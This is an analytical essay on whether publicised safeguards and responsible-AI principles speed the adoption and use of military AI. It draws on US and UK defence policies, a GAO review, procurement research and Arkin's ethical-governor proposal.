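# Do advertised safeguards speed the adoption and use of military AI?

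## The claim and how it could be tested

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer weapons or plan operations. The ministries that buy it and the companies that sell it usually present it together with its safeguards, which are technical features, procedures and rules meant to reduce the harm it does. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, would use its models on classified systems. The company had put off this step because it felt its safeguards were not ready. It wrote that the new agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments".

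OpenAI here gives its safeguards as a reason to field a system, and critics of military AI distrust this reasoning. They fear that assurances of precision or human control weaken resistance, that armed forces then get the system sooner and use force more often, and that the added force does more harm than the safeguards prevent. In *War in moderation*, L'Homme and Perez (2026), who studied the subject at Médecins Sans Frontières, followed official talk of precision from the Gulf War to Gaza. They concluded that it "makes the military option more politically acceptable" and could lower the threshold for using force. They quote many officials but do not identify a war or a strike that would not have happened without such talk.

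### Systems and safeguards

The term "AI" covers systems that do harm in quite different ways, so *Stop Saying "AI" (2026)*, a paper on military uses, judges particular applications rather than the technology as a whole. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, gives Project Maven, Lavender and Gospel as examples. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that recognises and classifies objects in battlefield data. Israel has used Lavender and Gospel to find targets from satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage.

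An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some drones are hard to classify because they fly under human control but finish the attack alone if they lose the connection to their operator. The newest type of military AI is the general language model, the kind behind chatbots. The Pentagon launched a platform for these models, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, according to *Military Implications in the Age of AI* (2025).

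An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter causes harm directly. A post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm indirectly, because a person still has to act on the system's proposal. How much protection that person adds has to be determined from evidence.

Safeguards vary as much as the systems do. Some are technical limits built into the machine or into the way a supplier delivers it. The Belfer Center describes warning systems that pause an attack when sensors detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites, and OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, off devices that could run them inside a weapon. Other safeguards require a person to approve a proposed attack before it goes ahead.

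Legal and policy review takes place before a weapon reaches the field. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, requires hardware and software tests, training, and use that complies with the law of war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Certification is a formal statement that a system has passed its tests. Ethical principles are more general. The Pentagon adopted five in 2020 and based its 2022 plan for "Responsible AI" on them. Suppliers add usage policies, which contractually limit what customers may do with a model.

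An automatic pause reduces the average harm per attack, while a review that rejects a weapon or delays it for a year reduces the number of attacks. A principle has neither effect until someone writes it into a specification, a test or an order.

### Four links

The critics' worry is a chain, and each link needs its own evidence:

1. A ministry or supplier makes a safety claim, a public or contractual statement that a safeguard exists and works.
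2. The claim weakens a political barrier, meaning opposition from publics, legislators, allies, officers or engineers that delays or blocks a system or a use of force.
3. Armed forces field the system sooner, or use force more often, than they otherwise would.
4. Total harm rises, or the conflict escalates: force between the opponents grows in intensity, scope or frequency.

Documents can show whether someone made a safety claim, but it is harder to establish whether the claim influenced anyone. Officials do sometimes name the audience they have in mind. *A Crash Course for the Warfighter on Responsible AI*, a blog post from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), told soldiers that responsible AI matters because top AI researchers care about it, and that these researchers tend to work outside government. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) that dealing early with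 the problems AI brings can strengthen public trust. Both texts show that officials hoped to win people over, but neither measures whether anyone changed their mind.

To show that a safety claim increased use, researchers need a comparison with a country, a period or a group of officials not exposed to such a claim. Historians can sometimes offer a substitute by judging what would have happened otherwise. Jeff Stern, for example, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the laser-guided Paveway bomb "solved a political problem as much as a tactical one" and let the United States fight when it otherwise might not have. Such a judgement is only as reliable as the evidence of what leaders would have done without the bomb.

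Even if all of this holds, total harm may still fall, because people who believe an assurance may take more risks as a result, but not enough to cancel all of the protection. Experiments with face masks illustrate this. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) had testers, with and without surgical masks, ask pedestrians in Paris for directions, and recorded the distance between them in more than 4,500 encounters. Pedestrians stood one to four centimetres closer to a masked tester. In a virtual-reality laboratory, 64 participants came 12 to 18 per cent closer to a masked character, and those whose sense of danger fell most moved closest.

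The researchers then modelled contagion using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, in which a mask only halved the risk and led its wearer to stand 15 centimetres nearer. The wearer was still safer with the mask. The size of this effect does not carry over to war, because a government may gain a great deal from strikes it could not previously justify, while a pedestrian gains almost nothing by standing closer.

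### Break-even growth

Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use, or H = N × h. If a safeguard cuts the harm per use by a fraction r and the number of uses grows by a factor g, the new total is gN × (1 − r)h. This exceeds the original total when g is greater than 1/(1 − r), the break-even growth. At r = 0.5, the armed forces would break even by doubling their uses, and at r = 0.8 by multiplying them by five.

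Take an invented air force that carries out 100 strikes a year, each of which kills two civilians on average.

| Case | Strikes | Deaths per strike | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| r = 0.5, strikes grow by half | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| r = 0.5, strikes triple | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| r = 0.8 as advertised, strikes triple | 300 | 0.4 | 120 |
| r = 0.25 in reality, strikes triple | 300 | 1.5 | 450 |

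If a safeguard halves the deaths per strike, 150 strikes kill fewer people than before and 300 strikes kill more. The last two rows describe a single decision, which officials base on the advertised r even though the number of deaths depends on the real r. Officials who believe the advertised 0.8 can triple the strikes and expect deaths to fall to 120, because tripling is well below the break-even growth of five. If the real figure is 0.25, the break-even growth is only 1.33, and 450 people die.

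An advertised safety figure can differ from the actual reduction in harm without any dishonesty. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans notes in a text on the site Science Serving Society that engineers' estimates normally assume users won't change their behaviour. A guardrail that should cut driver deaths on impact by 10 per cent will do so only if people drive as they did before. The figure may also measure something narrower than harm. L'Homme and Perez distinguish the accuracy of a strike from the extent of the damage and the correct identification of the target. For example, a bomb can land within a metre of the house it was aimed at when that house was the wrong target.

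Conditions also change. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, imagines an algorithm trained in cities that reliably flags hostile behaviour there but flags ordinary civilian life in the countryside. Its certificate would still be valid. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, so that "the battlefield has become a testing ground". If so, the real r of many systems is unknown when they are fielded.

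N in the formula has to include every strike, with or without AI, because an AI-assisted strike that replaces a cruder one doesn't increase the total. The harm per use, h, may also change as N grows. If an air force begins with isolated military sites and its additional strikes hit targets in apartment blocks, h rises with N, and the break-even point comes sooner than the formula suggests.

Legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett describe this kind of expansion in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). They argue that AI enlarges the set of people and objects that armies treat as legitimate targets, and that precision becomes a "misleading metric" if the scope and frequency of violence increase. They cite about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in the recent hostilities in Iran and a US military claim to have generated 1,000 targets an hour. These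 numbers are alarming, but calculating g or r would also require an estimate of how many strikes there would have been otherwise and how deadly they would have been.

The formula handles escalation poorly, because a single strike that draws another state into a war can do more harm than hundreds of strikes that do not. It also leaves out any harm that the use of force prevents.

### Risk compensation, moral hazard and appearances

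Several easily confused mechanisms could make safer-looking weapons more heavily used. Risk compensation is riskier behaviour by people who believe an activity has become safer. Under this theory, people "use up" the additional safety, as Hedlund put it in a lecture on injury prevention. Moral hazard is riskier behaviour by people who expect others to bear the consequences. The textbook case is insurance, and *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard of geoengineering?* (Tsipiras and Grant, 2022) defines moral hazard in terms of the insured party avoiding the full consequences of taking risks. *Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2021) cautions that what is called "moral hazard" is sometimes really risk compensation.

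Commanders are compensating for lower risk if they order more strikes because software has made each one less likely to kill bystanders. It is moral hazard if they order more because a drone keeps the pilot out of danger while people on the ground remain exposed. Researchers can distinguish the two by looking at how commanders respond to news that the software misidentifies people. That news should make commanders more hesitant if they were relying on the software's accuracy, but not if they were thinking of the pilot's safety.

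Blame can shift along with physical danger. Filler warns of a "moral car wash", in which leaders pass a lethal decision through layers of computation and confidence scores and come to see it as technically authorised, not as their own.

Some ethics claims exist mainly for appearance, and these require no change in how a weapon's users see its risks. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies have taken terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and stripped them of their established meaning. In their view, the resulting "veneer of safety" helps military adoption while standards drop. If no actual safeguard backs a claim, r is zero, the break-even growth is one, and any additional use at the old level of harm adds to the total. This is true even if the speaker is sincere, though sincerity matters for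 blame.

The behavioural effects cannot be taken for granted either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) derives conditions under which risk compensation weakens or reverses a gain in safety. But Reynolds, in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern*, found the general evidence for both moral hazard and risk compensation inconclusive.

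### Rival views

Safeguards may simply restrain military AI, in which case the safety claim is true. A review may hold back a weapon, or a human may refuse a bad target. The US government's effort to change its existing rules is one sign that they do slow deployment, since governments seldom remove barriers that have no effect. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Yet in 2023 the trade publication Breaking Defense could not establish whether any weapon had gone through the directive's review by senior officials, and the deputy secretary can waive most of that review for urgent military need.

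A documented case in which a review stopped or redesigned a system would better support this view, as would evidence that harm falls when oversight tightens and rises when it loosens. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* describes such a pattern in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition targeted civilians less under international scrutiny and more once UN monitoring weakened. This is suggestive, though the course of the war could also have affected the figures.

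Defenders of faster adoption can accept most of the critics' argument. They agree that credible safeguards help a system enter service, but count this as a benefit because they consider the system safer than what it replaces. Eoyang (2025), a former Pentagon official, writes in *Military AI needs guardrails* that protections should keep adoption "on track for success" rather than slow it. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, combines a policy of "maximizing autonomy" with requirements for review and verification.

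Filler argues on moral grounds that a commander who refuses a more precise and rigorously constrained AI option, and picks a less discriminating human process because it is familiar, accepts foreseeable and avoidable harm. The disagreement with the critics is about total harm. Fewer civilian deaths across all strikes, in fighting of comparable intensity, would support the defenders even if the number of strikes had grown, but a drop in deaths per strike would not be enough.

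A third group of observers thinks safety claims hardly affect the pace of adoption, because rivalry sets it. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, told the US Senate that the Pentagon must "accelerate—not slow" its adoption of responsible AI, and gave China's military ambitions as the reason. India fielded its Akashteer air-defence system in 2024 before it had fully written down the procedures for using it, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*. Adoption at the same speed with and without assurances would support this view, especially in a ministry that once gave them and then stopped. Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. China has adopted military AI quickly without formal principles like the Pentagon's, as the Belfer Center notes, but a government with few domestic critics to win over has little use for assurances.

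Competition between suppliers can have a similar effect. The Standard's *OpenAI details layered protections in US defense department pact* reports that on the Friday of OpenAI's deal, President Trump had ordered the government to stop working with OpenAI's rival Anthropic after a dispute over guardrails. OpenAI's promises may have made the agreement easier to reach, but the Pentagon had also just lost a supplier and may have wanted another on almost any terms.

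## What defence ministries say their AI principles are for

Years before its dispute with Anthropic, the U.S. Department of Defense explained what it wanted from its AI principles. In the foreword to the *Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation (S&I) Pathway* (2022), its plan for carrying them out, it wrote that the plan "helps to eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy" and "enables us to move faster". Britain's Ministry of Defence published an ethics policy in the same month and wanted it to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. Some critics suspect that ethical assurances serve to speed up adoption, and both ministries openly state that purpose.

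### From testing to trust to adoption

The secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for the department's AI in February 2020:

- *Responsible*: people exercise judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing and using AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: staff understand how a system works and can audit its data, methods and design.
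- *Reliable*: each system has a defined use, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness within that use.
- *Governable*: operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

All five principles concern how a system behaves and who is responsible for it. None rules out a type of weapon or limits how often a government may use one. In the break-even formula, the principles could lower h, the harm per use, but they do not limit N, the number of uses.

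In May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks turned the principles into a programme called Responsible AI. Her memorandum set six priorities, or tenets: governance, "warfighter trust", the life cycle of products and purchases, requirements checks, cooperation with allies and industry, and the workforce. It listed testing and real-time monitoring, the department's main technical safeguard, under "warfighter trust" because the department hoped they would build soldiers' trust.

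The Pathway's reasoning is that commanders hesitate to use a system whose behaviour they cannot predict, and officials hesitate to buy it. Testing, monitoring and clear lines of responsibility give them evidence of how it behaves. With that evidence, soldiers rely on the system, allies agree to work alongside it and the public accepts it, so the department fields AI faster. The department also said that without trust, soldiers and their leaders will not use AI effectively, and the American public will not support its continued use. It therefore wanted its staff to see Responsible AI as "an enabler for AI adoption, rather than a set of barriers".

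The sentence about the public comes closest to what the critics allege, because it presents public opposition as something that could stop military AI and ethical assurance as a way to prevent that. The sentence about soldiers is less open to that criticism. A gunner who ignores a target-recognition system because it was wrong last week poses little political obstacle, and the proper way to change the gunner's mind is to fix the system.

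*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that officials described the job of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division as "accelerating AI adoption by building trust" through rigorous testing and monitoring. The division was also to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers". Testing is therefore meant to persuade people to accept a system as well as to show whether it works. When a system does badly, trust in it should fall. If the department followed the test results, Responsible AI would speed up some systems and delay or end others, but the department's stated goal mentions only faster adoption. That goal gives the division good reason to find out whether a system works, but also some reason to want a favourable result. Its parent, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), is in the same position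 on a larger scale, because it leads both the adoption of AI and the oversight of Responsible AI.

### Britain's version

The British government presented its ethics policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), to Parliament together with its Defence AI Strategy, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. The policy has five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months and worked with a government centre for data ethics. The centre's account of the work, *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2022), describes the principles as a guide to "how the military and defence sector adopt AI", not to whether they should.

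The ministry defended this starting point by comparing AI with electricity. It reasoned that people planning a major system begin with what the system should achieve, without first debating whether electricity will make it unsafe, and that engineers deal with electrical hazards later, during design, manufacture and service. The ministry wanted to treat AI the same way, and warned that "early self-imposed limitations" could be arbitrary and would quickly go out of date. The comparison is reasonable for faults that engineers can design out. It is a weaker answer to someone who objects to a system's purpose, such as any machine that selects people to kill, because that person objects to the idea itself, which the ministry did not want to rule out early.

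The policy does require weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement". A person could satisfy this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic weapons faster than a human could react. A British weapon can therefore meet the requirement without anyone approving the individual shot. The public may well imagine something stricter when told that a human is always involved.

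The ministry was as frank as the Pentagon about political barriers. It wrote that failing to address people's concerns about AI would undermine its ability to operate, and that "we risk losing public consent" as a result. It said it had to be ethical, and be seen to be ethical, to keep the support of citizens, allies and partners. It described legal reviews of new weapons, which international law requires, partly as a way to reassure people, including politicians and the public. It added that not using AI might itself be unethical in some cases.

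One of the challenges the ministry lists is that AI may have "unintended side-effects on human behaviour" through the incentives it creates. This is close to risk compensation, and broad enough to cover a government that strikes more readily because it trusts its weapons. But the item is only one sentence long and gives no example of that kind.

Two years later the ministry issued a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It is stricter than the policy it puts into effect because it uses "must" to mark compulsory requirements. Its cover note loosens this somewhat. Many of the supporting tools did not exist yet, so officials called the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that could not meet a requirement were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. According to the note, the ministry wanted to assure "our leadership, our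 staff, Parliament and the public" that it was adopting AI safely.

JSP 936 has no list of forbidden systems. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could make it acceptable by following the directive. A team that takes the directive seriously may build a considerably safer weapon than it would have otherwise, but it will seldom decide not to build one.

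*Laying the Groundwork*, the ministry's 2025 report on its Responsible AI Senior Officers, describes how this works from day to day. Each of 17 defence organisations, from the Army to a state-owned steelmaker, has one of these officers, who submits a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. The officers do not test or certify systems themselves. Risks are managed at the lowest appropriate level to balance speed against safeguards, but a novel, high-risk or contentious use may need approval from very senior officials or a minister. The ministry says this helps to "accelerate" adoption because it gives people clarity and confidence, and because companies find it easier to work with a customer whose requirements they understand. The report mentions no system that an officer or minister refused or delayed. The ministry describes its implementation as "formative", and every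 organisation reported a shortage of qualified people.

The British defence ministry has justified at least one initiative for faster adoption without appealing to ethics. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, it announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI to the front line, citing an "urgent need for action". Observers who believe that competition drives adoption could cite this passage.

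### Allies and outside experts

NATO's members agreed on six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The strategy containing them also aims to speed up the adoption of AI and help allied forces operate together. JSP 936's cover note gives the practical reason: responsible procedures increase "the assurance between Allies". An artillery unit needs some grounds to trust a target it receives from another country's software. Allied governments also hope to influence countries outside the alliance. The UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* refers to developing norms with partners so that they can identify unethical uses of military AI and hold those responsible to account.

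The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international group of experts set up by the Dutch government, published *Responsible by Design* in 2025. The commission wants states to build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start. It has no forces to equip, so it has no adoption programme of its own to promote. It also has no power over any country's military.

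| Document | What it restricts | Speed | Does it bind? | Known refusal or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles, 2020 | Conduct and design; no type of weapon | The five principles set no pace | Department policy in general terms | None |
| Pathway, 2022 | Sets 64 lines of effort on testing, tools and staff | "Enables us to move faster" | A plan with assigned tasks | None |
| *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, 2022 | Requires human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets | "Enable – rather than constrain" | Ministry policy, alongside binding law | None |
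| JSP 936, 2024 | Design, testing and responsibility; no list of barred systems | Rejects the idea that ethics is a barrier to innovation | Yes where it uses "must", with time to comply | None |
| *Laying the Groundwork*, 2025 | Nothing new; senior or ministerial approval may be necessary | Policies "accelerate" adoption | A progress report | None named |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Conduct and design; no type of weapon | Part of a strategy to accelerate adoption | Political commitment by members | None |
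| Global Commission report, 2025 | Nothing directly | No adoption programme | Advice | Has no power to refuse |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because ministries keep many weapons decisions secret. A team may also drop an idea early because it would never pass, or redesign it until it does, and in both cases there is no refusal for outsiders to find. Still, a ministry that wants to show its safeguards working has good reason to publish an example with the sensitive details removed, and the British officers' report would have been a natural place for one.

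### Stated purpose and actual effect

These documents are good evidence of intent, but they call for some caution because officials were addressing more than one audience. Staff who write ethics policy in a department that prizes speed have to win over impatient commanders and engineers. They may call a safeguard an "enabler" to get it past people who would otherwise fight it, while privately expecting it to slow some projects. The statement in the British cover note that ethics is not a barrier to innovation is plainly meant for such readers. If officials did present safeguards this way to win support, the documents understate how much restraint they wanted.

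These documents provide very little evidence about the principles' effects. It would be better evidence if a committee released withheld money only after the ministry gave an assurance. The documents provide even less evidence about the use of force, because they use "adoption" to mean that a system enters service. In arguing for speed, no ministry estimates how many more strikes a trusted system might lead to.

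### Trust as a reason to adopt

One can also accept the ministries' stated purpose and see nothing wrong with it. People board aircraft because regulators have tested them, and they don't regard the certificate as a trick to increase flying. If testing shows that a system does its job with fewer mistakes than the method it replaces, resistance to it is based on an error, and correcting that error helps everyone, including civilians near the target.

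The British definition of assurance supports this reading. *Laying the Groundwork* defines it as gathering evidence and arranging it into a logical argument, so that decision-makers know how much confidence a system deserves. Without it, the ministry warned, armed forces may use a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, and miss its benefits. Delay can also endanger people. In bomb disposal, one of the uses mentioned in the foreword to JSP 936, unfounded distrust of a machine leaves a person doing work that the machine could do. GAO, which does not sell AI systems, likewise says the Pentagon must develop AI responsibly "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt it".

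This defence is sound provided that the tests have been carried out in circumstances like those of actual use and that a bad result can stop the system. A promise to test in future is no reason for trust today. The defence also applies only to what was tested. An air force can establish that its software recognises tanks in forests, but the public still will not know whether the government will go to war more often once it has the software. The comparison with aircraft fails here because people who are bombed, unlike passengers, have not chosen to take the risk.

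### The GAO review of October 2026

At a Senate committee's request, GAO examined how the Pentagon was carrying out its guidance, and its review gives the best public view of how the principles are applied. GAO describes Responsible AI as the department's approach to safe and trustworthy AI, with "a goal of speeding AI adoption" while respecting lawful and ethical principles. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 AI use cases, meaning specific situations in which it uses AI. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department's uses of AI extend well beyond targeting, and GAO does not treat them all as weapons.

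The safeguards had advanced more slowly. In April 2026, almost four years after the Pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, which put completion at about 55 per cent. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this with the department's own targets of 76 per cent by fiscal year 2025 and 84 per cent by fiscal year 2026. The department had missed the first target and had some months left to meet the second.

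The news site also highlighted GAO's finding that CDAO tracked which tasks were complete but had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. This finding matters more for total harm, because a completed task can be a guidance document or an appointment, and neither proves that any system became safer. Even if all 64 tasks were complete, r, the share of harm that the safeguards prevent, would still be unknown.

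The Responsible AI Division had permission from 2023 to employ ten people, including an AI ethicist, but in February 2026 it had only three. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other posts during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the department had moved CDAO down a level, so that it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. GAO had earlier recommended that the department make someone responsible for defining its AI workforce, and still listed that recommendation as open.

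The working council that is supposed to coordinate Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to the review quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit. Officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during those months that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and had trouble learning what others did. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter, and GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again".

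GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight.

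Six respondents had identified risks in operational use and four had not. The programme asks teams to look for risks, so finding some does not mean a team has failed. The four that found none may have had harmless projects or may not have looked very hard.

Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, as GAO cautions, and the answers came from the organisations that run the projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon's strategy memorandum of January 2026, which placed more weight on speed, cannot explain the results, because GAO conducted its survey between June and August 2025. Part of the explanation may be that the tenets are set out in a memo, which Czyz told NPR is "not a department instruction".

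The GAO review gives the critics considerable support. The Pentagon had cited its ethical principles for six years but had completed little more than half of the work meant to put them into practice. Such an assurance invites people to expect a larger r than the department can demonstrate. But the figures are equally consistent with the competition view. The department accumulated 378 uses of AI while the council did not meet and most of the division's posts were empty, so adoption probably did not depend on Responsible AI. The review cannot settle the matter because GAO did not set out to estimate how many systems the department would have fielded without the principles. The review offers less support for the view that the programme restrains military AI. The oversight bodies are a start, but they have nothing to enforce in a project whose specifications contain no Responsible AI requirements.

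GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed by email to both recommendations but had not carried out either by 22 October. Even a fully staffed division would have trouble checking some suppliers' models. The Air Force reported that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or other characteristics. If a supplier will not let the Pentagon inspect its model, the Pentagon can test the system in a sample of situations, but it has to take the supplier's word for how the system behaves in others.

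## How suppliers and buyers use safety claims in procurement

A ministry that has to rely on a supplier's unverified claims has usually missed earlier chances to check them. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) divide a typical purchase into six phases, in which the armed forces assess what they need, write technical requirements, invite bids, choose a supplier, manage the contract and delivery, and review the result.

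Suppose an army wants software that finds enemy vehicles in drone video. If it asks only for "reliable" software, every bidder will claim to be reliable, and that claim can pass through every phase of procurement without anyone testing it. The army could instead require that the software mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one, in snow as well as in summer. It can then check a bidder's claim with its own video. Lawyers and senior officials use the results to decide whether to approve the software, and the contract settles what the supplier must prove, who answers for failures and what either side may change later.

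Goussac and Boulanin want armed forces to write "explicit, testable and contractable" requirements before they invite bids, because safeguards are hard to add afterwards. They also want governments to publish the error rates they will accept and the tests they will use. Buyers also need their own experts or trusted outside evaluators to check suppliers' assurances.

### Where speed collides with checks

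Traditional procurement of a complex weapon can take decades. Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a House of Commons committee that AI companies develop products in weeks or months. Almost everyone involved finds the old process too bureaucratic, but its slow stages also give officials a chance to object. A ministry that removes those stages to save time may lose some oversight.

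AI software also keeps changing after the purchase. The old process is meant for a finished product that testers can check against fixed requirements. Some suppliers now sell AI as a service and update it continuously, so a test result may apply to a version that soldiers no longer use. Updates also complicate legal review. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether a "new" weapon would be lawful, but it does not define "new", so a government may be unsure whether an update calls for another review.

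Tests of AI also provide weaker evidence than tests of hardware. An aircraft part behaves predictably under given conditions, but engineers often cannot explain how a machine-learning system reached its output, and they can test it in only some of the situations where it will be used. Buyers can wait for firmer evidence or accept weaker evidence. If they are in a hurry and accept weaker evidence, they will rely more on the supplier's assurance.

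Goussac and Boulanin looked at three countries that have sped up their military purchases, including Ukraine and the United States. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from Brave1, a state-run online market with more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly undergo a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. Under its Replicator programme, the Pentagon set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using agreements that bypass the usual federal purchasing rules. Officials stressed that Replicator followed the Pentagon's AI ethics policies, but Goussac and Boulanin found it unclear how anyone could apply those policies on such a schedule.

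Britain now allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones, and aims to field a basic version early and improve it later. Its new procurement model includes no explanation of how the Ministry of Defence's ethical commitments apply. But the ministry has begun a trial of an "AI Model Arena", which tests suppliers' models against the ministry's own benchmarks and could help it rely less on suppliers' claims.

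Goussac and Boulanin base their study on public documents, interviews and a workshop, and do not present the three countries as typical. They show that governments want to buy faster and have not explained how their checks will keep up, but they do not identify a dangerous system that passed those checks as a result. They also believe that fast purchasing can be responsible. For instance, close contact with suppliers gives a ministry more chances to ask whether it needs AI for a task, although suppliers may use that contact to shape the requirement in their favour.

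### Arkin's ethical governor

Claims that software can make weapons behave lawfully are older than today's AI companies. In a 2007 technical report funded by the US Army, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor would sit between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes an attack.

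The governor would first turn the robot's sensor data into evidence about the target and its surroundings, then compare the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war. Any violation would block the attack. Even without one, the robot could attack only if its orders and rules of engagement called for an attack on that target. The governor would then estimate the damage to civilians and their property, and look for a weapon and firing position that kept this damage in proportion to the target's military importance. If it found none, the robot would hold its fire.

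Arkin argued that robots, though imperfect, could behave better than soldiers, because a robot feels no fear or anger and does not need to shoot early to protect itself. He cited an Army survey of American troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The survey gives reason to doubt that human judgement is a high standard, but it is not evidence about whether a robot could meet that standard.

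Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype and tested it in simulation. In one scenario, it blocked an attack on fighters gathered in a cemetery. The prototype did not address the hard problem of telling legitimate targets from other people. Arkin acknowledged that he was assuming a robot could do this, and critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied that no available sensor could do so reliably. A governor with flawless rules would still permit an attack on a wedding party if the cameras had classified the guests as fighters.

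Arkin's design nevertheless became part of the argument over whether to ban autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch answered Arkin in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 case for a ban. Critics objected that an unproven design made a whole class of weapons seem respectable, when most of them might never contain anything like it. The objection is fair when applied to people who cite Arkin's conclusion without his conditions. Arkin himself favoured a moratorium until such weapons could meet the standard he proposed.

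### The "ethical imperative" in Britain

Speakers at the Alan Turing Institute's AI UK event in March 2025 made a similar comparison between machines and soldiers. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports that industry figures and a retired senior Army officer saw an ethical imperative to deploy military AI. They said it would deter war, free up money and improve decisions, including the selection of targets. They also said Britain might fall irreversibly behind its adversaries without it.

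Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu offered the fullest ethical argument. He said the law of armed conflict requires that the target of an attack be positively identified and that the attack be necessary and proportionate. These tests can be applied to a machine as well as to a soldier, he argued, and if the machine does better, "it becomes unethical not to delegate authority" to it.

The "if" in Dear's statement makes it a prediction. Identification is fairly easy to measure, given enough images of known objects. Proportionality requires weighing expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and there is no agreed way to score it. A machine could therefore pass a test of identification while its performance on proportionality remained unknown. Dear also expected war to become too fast for human approval, and called keeping a person in the loop "a choice to lose". Other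 speakers in favour of military AI had stressed meaningful human oversight, so the case for deployment relied on a safeguard that Dear, also an advocate, expected to abandon.

The retired general Rupert Jones recommended using AI for office work first, to build confidence before moving on to weapons. An army would learn to manage its data this way, but success with paperwork is poor evidence that a system can recognise a target. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought today's AI was not good enough for lethal uses. She warned that people are more inclined to trust a machine when they have little time to overrule it, and that AI could lower the threshold for resorting to violence. Computer Weekly reports no measurements from either side.

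### Anthropic's two exceptions

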